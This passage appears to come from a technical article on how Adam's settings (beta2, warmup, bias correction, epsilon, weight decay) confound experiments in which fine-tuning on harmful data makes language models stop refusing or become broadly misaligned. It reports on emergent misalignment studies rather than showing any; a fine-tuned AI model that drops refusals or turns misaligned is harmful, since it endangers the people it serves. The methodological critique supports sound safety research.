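Marek and colleagues do propose a rule for beta2. The second moment has a half-life, the number of steps after which an old squared gradient counts half as much as it did. At a beta2 of 0.95 it is about 13.5 steps. With 16 examples per batch, that covers 216 examples, but with one example per batch it covers only 13 or 14, and the second moment becomes erratic. They recommend keeping the half-life fixed in tokens, which for examples of equal length means:

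```
new beta2 = old beta2 ^ (new batch / old batch)
```

When the batch size falls from 16 to 1, the formula raises beta2 from 0.95 to 0.997. To test the rule, Marek and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. With beta2 rescaled, the gap disappeared. When the example run's batch size rises from 8 to 64, the formula lowers beta2 from 0.999 to 0.992, as the rule by Malladi and colleagues does. The two papers differ on beta1, which Marek and colleagues found could stay at 0.9 throughout. The change in beta2 makes little difference in the example run, because the half-lives of 693 steps at batch size 8 and 86 steps at batch size 64 are both longer than the corresponding runs.

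They also fine-tuned all the weights of Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for five epochs on MATH, a set of competition math problems. One setup used batches of 16, built by gradient accumulation, with a beta2 of 0.95. The other used batches of 1 with a beta2 of 0.997 and took 16 times as many steps. They tried eight constant learning rates for each setup and concluded that Adam can be used with batch sizes as small as 1 if beta2 is set by the rule.

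This is their main argument against gradient accumulation. Accumulation uses memory to store the partial gradients and takes fewer steps from the same data, and the larger batch brought no benefit in their experiments. They advise using the smallest batch that keeps the hardware busy. In their runs, batches of 1 and 2 cut hardware utilisation by 30 to 70%. They make an exception for training on several devices that each hold a copy of the model, where communication between the copies is the bottleneck.

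The advice suits someone who wants a good model with limited computing resources, but not someone repeating a published experiment. If the original run used gradient accumulation to reach a batch size of 64, training without it increases the number of steps from 48 to 375, which may affect refusals as well as the loss.

The step count can also overstate how far the weights move when software stores them in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about 2.4 decimal digits of precision. Marek and colleagues warn that ordinary rounding then biases small updates. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. A step of 0.00001 rounds back to the old value every time, so a weight of that size would not move in 375 steps. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights prevents this, as does stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that preserve the average.

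### Telling the effect of the data from the effect of the steps

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 harmful examples in separate runs of three epochs each, and the model becomes more harmful with each increase in dataset size. At a batch size of 8, the runs take 39, 375 and 3,750 steps. The larger datasets contain more variety, but they also lead to more weight updates, so we can't tell from the results which of the two made the model more harmful. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, the 100-example run likewise took ten times as many steps as the 10-example run.

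Researchers who want to show that very little data is enough often use fewer examples and more epochs. With a batch size of 8, training on 100 examples for 30 epochs takes 390 steps, slightly more than the 375 steps for 1,000 examples over three epochs. The claim that 100 examples were enough may be correct, but it leaves out that the model trained on each of them 30 times.

Even with the same number of steps, repeating examples can have a large effect. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on long worked solutions with a batch size of 1, holding the number of steps fixed while trading unique examples against epochs. Over 51,200 steps, the open model Olmo3-7B scored 17.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest after one pass through 51,200 examples, and 42.3% after 16 passes through 3,200. Part of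 the gap came from unfinished answers, as models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. The learning rate was the one that worked best for the single pass, so it did not favour repetition. Whether harmful data behave like worked solutions is an open question.

A less visible problem is that the conditions being compared may train for different numbers of steps. If a harmful dataset has 500 examples and its harmless control has 2,000, the control gets four times as many steps at the same number of epochs. Using equal numbers of examples does not always solve this, because some software packs short examples together into sequences of fixed length, and the step count then depends on tokens. With fully packed sequences of 2,048 tokens and a batch size of 8, three epochs take 57 steps for 1,000 examples of 300 tokens, and 276 steps for 1,000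 examples of 1,500 tokens. Even without packing, longer answers put more tokens into each batch, which probably makes the gradient less noisy and Adam's steps larger. The difference in tokens can be large. The four datasets used by O'Neill and colleagues had equal numbers of examples, but differed by a factor of 18 to 23 in the number of tokens that counted towards the loss.

The remedy is to set the number of steps directly and vary it separately from the data. For the question of dataset size, four runs are enough, all with the same batch size and peak learning rate:

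| | 39 steps | 375 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 3 epochs | about 29 epochs |
| 1,000 examples | about 0.3 epochs | 3 epochs |

Comparing the two runs in a column shows the effect of the data at equal steps, and comparing the two in a row shows the effect of more steps on the same data. The 100 examples should be a subset of the 1,000, as in the nested datasets of Kopiczko and colleagues. Each run also needs its own learning-rate schedule, because a checkpoint saved at step 39 of a longer run was trained with different learning rates from a run planned for 39 steps. When the steps and batch size are fixed, no design can separate the effect of having fewer unique examples from the effect of repeating each one more often.

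Training runs on a harmful dataset and its control should use the same number of examples, tokens and steps. Even with equal steps, the weights can move different distances if the model fits one dataset sooner and its gradients shrink. Comparing the runs at equal training loss is a useful second check, since in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) misalignment followed the training loss more closely than the learning-rate schedule.

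## Warmup, decay and bias correction in short runs

The sums so far used a constant learning rate, but few configurations do. Most lower the rate during the run (*decay*), and many first raise it from a low value to its peak over the first steps (*warmup*). The summed learning rate therefore depends on the schedule as well as the number of steps.

The two common kinds of decay both run from the peak to zero. Linear decay follows a straight line. Cosine decay follows half a wave, so the rate falls slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. In a run of T steps, after k steps, the next step has this rate:

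```
linear:  lr = peak × (1 − k / T)
cosine:  lr = peak × (1 + cos(π × k / T)) / 2
```

Linear and cosine decay to zero both average half the peak learning rate. Over the 375 steps of the example run, the learning rates sum to about 188 times the peak under either schedule, compared with 375 times the peak under a constant rate. Two runs with a reported learning rate of 1e-5 can therefore differ by a factor of two in their summed learning rate because one decays the rate and the other keeps it constant. Some schedules decay to a tenth of the peak instead of zero, and these average 55% of the peak.

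Warmup usually raises the learning rate linearly, so step t of a W-step warmup uses peak × t / W. If a decay to zero follows, the warmup barely changes the sum of the learning rates. With linear decay, the graph of the rate is a triangle whose area depends only on the length of the run and the peak rate, not on when the peak occurs. If a constant rate follows, the warmup reduces the sum by about peak × W / 2. The table shows the results for the example run, with movements as a percentage of a typical weight of 0.02.

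| Schedule | Sum, in peak rates | Share of the sum in the first half | Steady gradient | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 375 | 50% | 19% | 1.0% |
| 10% warmup, then constant | 357 | 47% | 18% | 0.9% |
| Linear decay | 188 | 75% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Cosine decay | 188 | 82% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 10% warmup, then linear decay | 188 | 72% | 9% | 0.6% |

Learning-rate decay reduces a weight's net movement less when its gradients are noisy than when they are consistent. Noisy gradients move the weight in a random walk, whose length depends on the squares of the learning rates, so the high early rates have more influence.

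Decay also puts most of the training early in the run. With linear decay over three epochs, the first epoch supplies 56% of the summed learning rate and the last supplies 11%. For a checkpoint from step 39 of the example run, the summed learning rate is already 37 times the peak rate, compared with 20 times for a complete 39-step run.

Two schedules whose learning rates have the same sum can also move a weight by different amounts. In the earlier example, the weight whose gradient drops to a hundredth of its initial size after ten steps moved about 36 times the learning rate, with a constant rate and a beta2 of 0.999. Under linear decay from the same peak, it moves about 25 times the peak rate. The decay halves the sum of the learning rates but reduces the movement by only about 30%, because much of the movement happens early, while the rate is still high.

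### A warmup longer than the run

A configuration can give the warmup as a share of the run or as a number of steps, and the number of steps is a trap. Suppose someone copies a warmup of 100 steps from a long run into a run of 43 steps, the length of Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs. The rate is still climbing when the run ends, at 43% of the peak:

```
sum = (1 + 2 + ... + 43) / 100 ≈ 9.5 peak rates
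```

The learning rates over the run would have summed to 43 times the peak with a constant rate and 22 times the peak with linear decay. (If the software starts the warmup at exactly zero, the sum for the schedule used here is 9.0 times the peak, and the first step doesn't change the weights.) The configuration file lists the full peak rate, and multiplying that by the number of steps overestimates the sum by a factor of 4.5.

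Changing the batch size can cause the same problem even if the schedule stays the same. With 100 warmup steps and then a constant rate, the learning rates in the example run add up to 326 times the peak rate at batch size 8. On eight GPUs, the same file gives a batch size of 64 and only 48 steps, and the sum falls to 11.8 times the peak rate. The sum is 28 times smaller, although there are only 7.8 times fewer steps. If the model in such a run still refuses harmful requests after training on harmful data, the warmup may be the reason.

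Setting the warmup as a share of the total steps avoids this. A common choice is 10%, which is four or five steps in a 43-step run.

### Why a slow start suits Adam

Adam takes smaller steps for weights with noisy gradients, but it needs several gradients to detect the noise. At step 1 it has only one, so every weight moves by the full learning rate, even if its gradient is so noisy that the direction is nearly random.

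The damping builds up over the next steps. For a purely noisy gradient and a beta1 of 0.9, the typical update is 1.00 times the learning rate at step 1, 0.45 at step 5, 0.33 at step 10 and 0.26 at step 20, approaching a long-run value of 0.23. Adam therefore takes its largest steps when it has the least information about the gradients, and a warmup makes those steps small. *AdamD* (St John, 2021) gives much the same reason for starting with small steps, which is that the moving averages are not yet well initialised.

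This argument supports a warmup of perhaps 10 to 20 steps, and only when the batches differ. In the 10-example run by Qi and colleagues, they did not. But warmup may help for other reasons, including the shape of the loss around the starting weights.

### What bias correction does

Without bias correction, the update is m / √v. Both running averages are too small at first, but by different factors. After one step with gradient g and the default betas, m is 0.1 × g and √v is √0.001 × g, or about 0.032 × g, so the ratio is about 3.2 when it should be 1.

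The error grows before it shrinks, because the first moment catches up within a few dozen steps while the second takes thousands:

```
uncorrected update / corrected update = (1 − beta1^t) / √(1 − beta2^t)
```

The next table gives this ratio for three pairs of beta1 and beta2.

| Step | 0.9 and 0.999 | 0.9 and 0.95 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
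| 100 | 3.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 375 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without bias correction, Adam's updates at the default betas are too large by a factor that peaks at 6.6 on step 12 and is still 1.8 at the end of the 375-step example run. With a steady gradient and a constant learning rate, uncorrected updates would move a weight about 1,090 times the learning rate over those 375 steps, instead of 375 times. In a 43-step run they would move it about 245 times the learning rate instead of 43, nearly six times as far as they should. The factor depends only on the betas and the step number, so it is the same for every weight and every dataset.

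*On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) describes bias correction as an implicit warmup, because the correction can be moved into the learning rate, where it becomes a multiplier far below 1 in the early steps. The algebra is right, but the name can mislead. The multiplier only offsets a ratio that would otherwise be too large, and the corrected first step is still a full learning rate for every weight. Keeping the first steps small requires an explicit warmup as well.

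St John also objected that the multiplier is a poor warmup, since at the default betas it falls from 0.32 to 0.15 before rising. *AdamD* proposes a variant that corrects only the second moment. With a steady gradient, its step size rises from 10% of the learning rate at the first step to 65% at the tenth and 88% at the twentieth, as a warmup should. St John plotted the multiplier but did not train a model with it.

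### How a missing correction made BERT unstable

Google released BERT, a model widely used for text classification, in 2018. The BERT team left bias correction out of its fine-tuning optimizer, and the main open-source libraries copied the code. Hugging Face restored the correction as its default in July 2019, but by then many published results relied on the uncorrected version.

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning the large BERT model on small datasets gave erratic results. The random seed determines the order of the data and the starting weights of the new output layer. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds could perform very differently, with one no better than guessing. Researchers usually responded by training many times and keeping the best model.

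Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned BERT-large with 50 seeds on each of four small datasets, with and without bias correction. On RTE, where the model must decide whether one passage implies another, 48% of the uncorrected runs finished below 55% accuracy, close to chance. With bias correction, results varied much less between seeds on all four datasets, and five or ten seeds were enough to find a good model.

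These runs already had a warmup over the first 10% of steps, followed by linear decay, but this was not enough to offset the missing bias correction. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, so three epochs at the paper's batch size of 32 take 234 steps, and the warmup lasts 23. When the learning rate reached its peak of 2e-5, updates were still about six times too large, as if the peak had been 1.2e-4. At the last step they were still 2.2 times too large.

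The uncorrected runs had a higher training loss on average, so the failed models had underfitted rather than overfitted. The correction made no difference on the full MNLI dataset, which is large enough that most steps come after the ratio has settled near 1. Both results fit the idea that the early steps were too large.

Mosbach and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis. In their failed runs, the gradients in BERT's lower layers had nearly vanished, and the training loss stayed at the level of random guessing. They also tested the common explanation that small datasets cause the instability, by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from each of three larger datasets with 25 seeds. Many runs failed when they trained for three epochs, or 189 steps at a batch size of 16. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would take, only one run failed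 across the three datasets, although accuracy was still lower than with the full data.

They concluded that stability depends on the number of steps and not on the size of the dataset. But their default optimizer left out the bias correction, and their warmup took 10% of the steps. A longer run therefore had a longer warmup, more steps after the error from the missing correction had faded, and a larger summed learning rate. The experiment rules out the small dataset as the cause of the failures, but it doesn't show which of these changes prevented them. Lowering the learning rate and training for longer also stabilised the runs, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, too, longer training eventually made up for the missing correction.

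### Pretraining with and without the correction

Laing and Orvieto (2025) argued in *Simplifying Adam* that Adam does not need bias correction. They pretrained a 160-million-parameter language model on 2.5 billion tokens with and without the correction, over a range of learning rates. They compared the default betas with setting both to 0.95, and a constant learning rate with a 10% warmup followed by cosine decay to zero.

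| | Warmup and cosine decay | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Betas of 0.9 and 0.999 | Same best result, but more sensitive to the learning rate without the correction | Worse without the correction |
| Betas of 0.95 and 0.95 | Same result | Slightly better without the correction |

The ratios in the earlier table account for most of this pattern. With both betas at 0.95, omitting bias correction makes the first steps smaller. This acts as a brief warmup, which helps if the run has no other. At the default betas, omitting the correction makes the first steps larger. A learning-rate warmup can compensate for either effect, particularly in pretraining, where a warmup over 10% of the run lasts hundreds of steps.

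Laing and Orvieto recommend dropping bias correction altogether. Their data are compatible with the BERT results because Laing and Orvieto compared the best results over many learning rates, and a search over learning rates can compensate for an error in the step size. Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate at 2e-5. A researcher who copies a learning rate from a paper into a 43-step run is also using a fixed rate, and the run has far too few steps for the error to fade. Laing and Orvieto did not test language-model fine-tuning, so their advice does not justify removing the correction from a short run at the default betas.

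Current versions of PyTorch and the other major frameworks include bias correction, so the error mostly affects old BERT papers and custom optimizers. Reproducing an old result with a current library may require a higher nominal learning rate to make the updates as large as the original ones.

### Schedules in emergent-misalignment experiments

If emergent misalignment depended on the path the weights take during training, a different learning-rate schedule might produce a model that learns the narrow task and still behaves well elsewhere. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested this by fine-tuning an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA on risky financial advice, using cosine schedules with and without restarts, and cyclic schedules in which the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. The cosine runs took about 300 steps, with warmups of 5, 30 or 80 steps.

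They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, which a language model assigned on a scale from 0 to 100. On 24 questions about harmful topics, the largest difference in alignment score within such a pair was 14 points. It shrank to 4 points on 100 questions and 1.5 points on 320, which suggests that the large differences were mostly sampling noise. On the 320 questions, training loss and alignment score had a correlation of 0.84, so models that fitted the bad advice better tended to score worse. The correlation was 0.51 on 200 general questions.

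The test was narrower than the list of schedules suggests because, for a given peak, the schedules changed when the learning rate was high but barely changed its sum over the run. With cosine decay to zero, the learning rates over 300 steps add up to about 150 times the peak, whether the warmup takes 5 steps or 80. A restart returns the rate to the peak, but each cycle still averages half the peak. Runs with the same peak rate had similar loss curves. The peak was 1e-5 in some runs and 3e-5 in others, and this threefold difference probably caused much of the variation in loss.

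The results suggest that, for one model and one dataset, the shape of the schedule matters little when the summed learning rate is the same. A schedule that changes the sum, such as an unfinished warmup, could well make a difference. The correlation also cannot separate how much the model learned from how far the optimizer moved it, because a higher learning rate increases both.

The summed learning rate also shows how well the researchers behind *BLOCK-EM* matched their two schedules, the linear decay for one-epoch runs and the constant rate, half as high, for longer ones. One epoch of 5,900 examples in batches of 64 takes 93 steps, and the first-epoch sums agree to within about 1%:

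```
linear decay:   47 × 7.5e-5  ≈ 0.00353
constant rate:  93 × 3.75e-5 ≈ 0.00349
```

Stretching the linear schedule over two epochs would have broken the match, because the learning rates in the first epoch would have summed to 70 times the peak rate instead of 47 times. A constant rate also gives each epoch the same sum, which makes a graph of misalignment against epochs easier to read.

The two schedules match well for weights with steady gradients and less well for others. In the 375-step example, linear decay from twice the constant rate moves the weight whose gradient falls to a hundredth after ten steps by about 50 times the constant learning rate, compared with 36 times under the constant schedule. The *BLOCK-EM* paper does not test whether the two schedules produce equally misaligned models.

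### Warmup and the "safety basin"

Chen, Wen and colleagues connect warmup to safety more directly in *A Better Start* (AAAI 2026). They borrow the idea of a *safety basin*, a region around the pretrained weights in which a model's behaviour stays aligned and reliable. They argue that large early steps can push the weights out of this region and that warmup helps keep them inside.

One illustration plots the path of plain gradient descent, with and without warmup, over the loss of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Without warmup, the path takes large early steps and leaves the low-loss region. The plot doesn't show how warmup affects refusals of harmful requests, because the loss measures task performance and RoBERTa is not a chat model that could refuse.

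At a high learning rate, warmup can keep some runs from collapsing. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with Adam for ten epochs at a peak rate of 1e-4, five times the rate in the BERT experiments. With decay but no warmup, accuracy on QNLI, a two-way classification task, was 50.5%, about chance. Adding warmup in the first epoch raised it to 90.2%. Warmup also raised accuracy from 31.8% to 84.4% on MNLI, which has three classes, but only from 84.1% to 85.9% on MRPC, a paraphrase task.

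Chen and colleagues also propose a warmup that multiplies the loss by a factor based on how sharply the loss reacts to changes in the learning rate. Their explanation assumes that a larger gradient produces a larger step, as it does in plain gradient descent. However, their main experiments use Adam, which cancels a constant factor and most of a slowly changing one. In one comparison, final accuracy was still higher with the factor (87.5%) than without it (85.9%). The difference may come from giving some batches more weight than others, or from chance variation between seeds.

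The paper's measurements cover only task performance and training time. A model can stay accurate while it stops refusing harmful requests, so the results don't show whether warmup protects safe behaviour. A direct test would be to fine-tune a chat model with and without warmup, with the learning rate summed over all steps held equal, and compare attack success rates.

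## Epsilon when gradients are very small

The step sizes worked out so far assume that gradients are far larger than epsilon. In a model with billions of weights, this assumption can fail. If a weight's gradient is g at every step, each update has the same form as Adam's first step:

```
update = lr × g / (|g| + epsilon)
```

A gradient 100 times as large as epsilon moves the weight by 99% of the learning rate, one equal to epsilon moves it by 50%, and one a tenth as large moves it by 9%. When the gradient is far smaller than epsilon, the denominator is nearly constant and the update is about (lr / epsilon) × g. This is plain gradient descent with a learning rate of lr / epsilon, which is 1,000 at the example run's settings.

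When gradients are this small, the scale of the loss matters again. With an epsilon of 1e-8, multiplying the loss by 10 raises the update for a gradient of 1e-9 from 9% to 50% of the learning rate. For a gradient of 1e-6, the same change only raises the update from 99.0% to 99.9%.

When gradients are noisy, the number to compare with epsilon is the root of the second moment, because epsilon multiplies whatever step Adam would otherwise take by this factor:

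```
share of the update that remains = √v_hat / (√v_hat + epsilon)
```

Epsilon therefore reduces the update by only 1% for a weight whose gradient averages 1e-9 with noise of 1e-6. The update is small because of the noise.

### Why the gradient of a single weight is small

Gradients can be very small partly because the software usually averages the loss over tokens. In a batch of 2,000 answer tokens, each token contributes only 1/2,000 of its gradient, and contributions that point in different directions partly cancel.

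In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks that break down a language model's internal activity into separate features. Most of the experiments used batches of 131,072 tokens, and averaging over the batch often made the gradients so small that Adam was no longer invariant to the scale of the loss. Lowering epsilon solved the problem. Many runs used 6.25e-10, a sixteenth of the usual default, and some of the largest used even less. Once epsilon was small enough, tuning it further brought no significant benefit.

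Gradients are also small when the model already predicts the training data well. A chat model may do so from the start of fine-tuning on a harmless dataset whose answers resemble the model's own.

The number of weights matters most in the arithmetic. Training software often logs the *gradient norm*, the overall length of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared gradients. With n trained weights, the root-mean-square gradient of a single weight is:

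```
typical gradient = gradient norm / √n
```

For 7 billion weights, √n is about 83,700, so a gradient norm of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gradient of 1.2e-7. A weight with this gradient takes 92% of its nominal step when epsilon is 1e-8, but only about 1% when epsilon is 1e-5. The table repeats the calculation for other norms.

| Gradient norm, 7 billion weights | Typical gradient | Epsilon 1e-8 | Epsilon 1e-6 | Epsilon 1e-5 |
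|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2e-5 | 99.9% | 92% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 1.2e-6 | 99% | 54% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 1.2e-7 | 92% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 0.001 | 1.2e-8 | 54% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

With an epsilon of 1e-5, a run with a gradient norm of 1 takes steps about 45 times as large as a run with a gradient norm of 0.01. Fine-tuning on two different datasets can therefore move the model very different distances at the same nominal learning rate.

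The percentages are upper limits on the average over all weights, because real gradients are uneven and a few large ones can make up most of the norm. Suppose 1% of the weights account for 99% of the squared norm. At a norm of 0.01, the other weights then have typical gradients of 1.2e-8. With an epsilon of 1e-8, their updates keep 55% of their size instead of 92%.

### Checking a run from its log

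Anyone with a log of the gradient norm can make a rough check. Epsilon halves the typical step when the norm equals this threshold:

```
threshold = epsilon × √n
```

For 7 billion trained weights, the threshold is about 0.0008 at an epsilon of 1e-8 and 0.84 at 1e-5. For a LoRA run with 20 million trained weights, the thresholds at those epsilons are 0.000045 and 0.045, respectively. Epsilon hardly affects a typical weight when the gradient norm is 100 times the threshold, but it removes more than half of the step when the norm is below the threshold.

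Only trained weights count towards n. If the logged norm was measured before clipping, any value above the clipping limit should be replaced with the limit, because Adam receives the clipped gradient.

The current gradient norm alone can overstate epsilon's effect, because the second moment also contains earlier gradients. In a short run with a beta2 of 0.999, the root mean square of all the norms so far gives a better estimate. Suppose the norm is 1 for ten steps and 0.01 after that. At step 100, the root mean square is still 0.32. With 7 billion weights and an epsilon of 1e-5, the update is then 27% of what it would be without epsilon, whereas using the current norm alone would give 1.2%. By then, the large early gradients have already made Adam's step small.

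A saved optimizer state allows a more precise check because it contains the second-moment estimate for every weight. After applying the bias correction, a researcher can count the weights whose √v_hat is below, say, ten times epsilon.

### Inside or outside the square root

The value of epsilon means little without its position in the formula. Kingma and Ba's algorithm and PyTorch add it after taking the square root, but other versions add it before:

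```
outside:  lr × m_hat / (√v_hat + epsilon)
inside:   lr × m_hat / √(v_hat + epsilon)
```

When epsilon is inside the square root, it is added to the squared gradient, so a value of 1e-8 shrinks the step even for gradients as large as about 1e-4. In the 7-billion-weight example with a gradient norm of 0.01, an epsilon of 1e-8 leaves 92% of the step when it is outside the root and 0.12% when it is inside.

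Epsilon must be squared to have roughly the same effect inside the square root. *On the O(√d / K^1/4) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ1 Norm* (2025) puts epsilon inside the root in its analysis, so it gives PyTorch's default of 1e-8 as about 1e-16. The paper also measured the variance of the gradient noise in GPT-2 during training on web text. The variance averaged about 1e-10 per weight, which corresponds to noise of about 1e-5, a thousand times PyTorch's default epsilon. The default would therefore have had almost no effect on a typical weight in that run.

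Agarwal, Anil and colleagues (2020) warned in *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates* that epsilon may be a hidden confounder in experiments, because its position in the update formula and its default value vary between frameworks and optimizers. Some popular codebases for training language models default to 1e-5, a thousand times PyTorch's value, according to Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

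Short runs are also sensitive to whether epsilon is added before or after bias correction. If an implementation moves the bias correction into the learning rate and adds epsilon to the uncorrected √v, the effect is the same as dividing epsilon by √(1 − beta2^t) in the standard formula. At a beta2 of 0.999, epsilon is then effectively 32 times as large at step 1, 4.9 times at step 43 and 1.8 times at step 375. With a typical gradient of 1.2e-7 and an epsilon of 1e-8, the first step is 27% of the learning rate instead of 92%.

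### LoRA's first two steps

In LoRA, some gradients are exactly zero at the start. LoRA trains two thin matrices, A and B, and usually starts A with small random numbers and B with zeros. Their product is zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. The gradient of A has B as a factor, so it is also zero at step 1. Adam calculates 0 / (0 + epsilon) and leaves A unchanged.

Here epsilon serves its original purpose of preventing division by zero. Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying an epsilon of exactly zero and leaving a weight unchanged while its second moment is zero. A would stay unchanged at step 1 under that rule too.

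The gradient of B is not zero, so the first step moves each number in B by about one learning rate. This gives A a small gradient, g, at step 2. Its two moments now contain one zero and one g, and with the default betas:

```
m_hat  = 0.1 × g / (1 − 0.9²)           ≈ 0.526 × g
√v_hat = √( 0.001 × g² / (1 − 0.999²) )  ≈ 0.707 × |g|
update = lr × 0.526 / 0.707              ≈ 0.74 × lr
```

The size of the gradient g cancels in Adam's update, so Adam moves A by 74% of the learning rate at step 2 even when g is tiny, unless g is so small that epsilon is no longer negligible in the denominator. Plain gradient descent would hardly move A at this point.

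Whether epsilon has a noticeable effect depends on how small g is. Suppose the frozen matrix is 4,096 wide, the learning rate is 1e-4 and the gradients for the full matrix are 1.2e-7. Without LoRA's constant scaling factor, each gradient in A is then the sum of 4,096 products, each of one number in B (plus or minus 1e-4) and one of those gradients. If the products all have the same sign, g is about 4.9e-8, and an epsilon of 1e-8 reduces the step from 74% to 58% of the learning rate. If their signs are random, most of the sum cancels, so g is about 7.7e-10 and the step is only 4% of the learning rate.

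Real runs should fall in between. A warmup makes the first values in B smaller, which makes g smaller too. As B grows over the following steps, g grows and the damping fades. The effect could still matter in a 43-step run. At a constant rate of 1e-4, a steady gradient would move a number in A by up to about 0.004 over the run, which is a large change if the number started at around 0.01.

### Experiments that changed epsilon

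Most published tests of epsilon come from pretraining. Walsh and colleagues lowered AdamW's epsilon from 1e-5 to 1e-8 while looking for ways to stop the loss and gradient spikes seen in their earlier models. The training loss fell faster, and the gradient norm settled sooner and stayed lower. They attribute this to larger updates early in training, when they had often seen instability.

The gradient-norm calculation supports that explanation. Training for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 clipped the gradient norm at 1, so the typical gradient per parameter could not exceed 1.2e-5. An epsilon of 1e-5 would have reduced the average update to at most 54% of its size without epsilon, and to less than that whenever the norm was below 1.

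Orvieto and Gower found much less sensitivity in their 160-million-parameter model. They tuned the other settings for an epsilon of 1e-8 and then changed only epsilon:

| Epsilon | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1e-3 | 23.34 ± 0.31 |
| 1e-6 | 21.56 ± 0.19 |
| 1e-8 | 21.86 ± 0.21 |
| 1e-10 | 21.87 ± 0.04 |
| 1e-12 | 21.89 ± 0.20 |
| 1e-15 | 21.91 ± 0.18 |

They concluded that epsilon was not crucial in their experiments. This is compatible with the OLMo 2 result, because their model was much smaller and they did not test 1e-5. The square root of 160 million is about 12,600, so at a norm of 1 the typical gradient is 7.9e-5. An epsilon of 1e-6 then leaves about 99% of the update, and lowering it further can add at most 1%. At 1e-3, only 7% remains, and perplexity was clearly worse.

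Model size had a similar effect in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), which trained models with both transformer and state-space layers for 2,000 steps. Varying epsilon from 1e-10 to 1e-6 changed the loss by less than 0.07, but raising it to 1e-4 increased the loss by 0.10 in a model 256 wide and by 0.30 in one 1,024 wide. An epsilon that is safe in a small test model may therefore be too large in a bigger one.

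Lowering epsilon stops helping once epsilon is well below the typical √v_hat. *A Self-Generated Floor on Adam's ε* (2026) points out that, in ordinary training, minibatch noise also keeps the second moment from shrinking to zero.

A large epsilon can be a deliberate choice. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses Adam to learn which parts of a language model are responsible for an output. When the parts were individual neurons, Adam with an epsilon of 1e-8 did worse than gradient descent. Raising epsilon to 1e-2 and retuning the learning rate closed the gap. The paper attributes this to useful information in the gradients' relative sizes. Raising epsilon also shrinks the steps, so a comparison at a fixed learning rate would mix the two effects.

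The formula is less reliable for predicting total movement, because changing epsilon also changes the gradients that follow. Kyo (2026), in *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε*, tested this in a small transformer by tracking the output weights for one rare token. Kyo recorded the gradients at an epsilon of 1e-8, calculated how far those same gradients would have moved the weights at a higher epsilon, and then retrained the model at that epsilon. At 1e-4, the weights in the main setup's first three seeds moved 8.9 to 11.4 times as far as predicted. At 1e-5, they moved about 3.2 to 3.7 times as far, within the factor-of-four tolerance Kyo had set in advance.

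One likely reason is that a weight that has moved less still has further to go, so its gradient stays larger for longer. Kyo's runs lasted 60,000 steps. In a run of a few dozen steps, this effect has much less time to build up, so the formula is probably more accurate, but nobody appears to have checked this.

Direct measurements of epsilon's effect in language-model fine-tuning are hard to find. The arithmetic from pretraining still applies, because it depends only on the optimizer and the size of the gradients, but the effects on loss may differ. Pretraining starts from random weights and runs for many thousands of steps, so it can recover from a slow start, whereas a short fine-tuning run may end too soon. At the usual 1e-8, epsilon should make little difference to a typical weight unless the gradient norm is very low, but at 1e-5 it could be the main reason a large model barely changed.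 Repeating the run at 1e-10 with the same seed and comparing how far the weights moved would show whether epsilon was the reason in that experiment.

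## What weight decay does in a short run

In a short AdamW run at common settings, weight decay is far too weak to hold the weights back, so a paper that describes such a model as "regularized with weight decay" can mislead readers. In plain Adam, however, the same coefficient can shrink many of the weights by nearly a fifth.

### Decay inside and outside the rescaling

The older way to shrink weights is an *L2 penalty*, which adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This adds λ × w to the gradient of each weight, whereas AdamW's decoupled decay bypasses the gradient. In plain gradient descent, the two methods give the same result once λ is adjusted for the learning rate. They differ in Adam because it divides the penalty's gradient by the root of the second moment, along with the rest of the gradient. The penalty therefore shrinks weights with large loss gradients less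 than those with small ones, while decoupled decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no L2 coefficient can reproduce decoupled decay if the optimizer scales the gradients of different weights differently.

"Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization" compared AdamW with Adam plus an L2 penalty on image recognition, training residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a shrunken version of ImageNet for 100 to 1,800 epochs. Adam's best results were about as good with the penalty as without it. AdamW's test error was 15% lower, in relative terms, than Adam's with the penalty. AdamW's best decay also depended less on the learning rate, which made both easier to tune.

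These runs were much longer than a small fine-tuning run. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 epochs in batches of 128 take 39,100 steps. Loshchilov and Hutter found that longer runs needed less decay per step, and suggested making it proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps. By that rule, a 375-step run would need about ten times as much decay per step as a 39,100-step run. They based the formula on only a few experiments, none of which fine-tuned a language model.

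### The example run with a decay of 0.01
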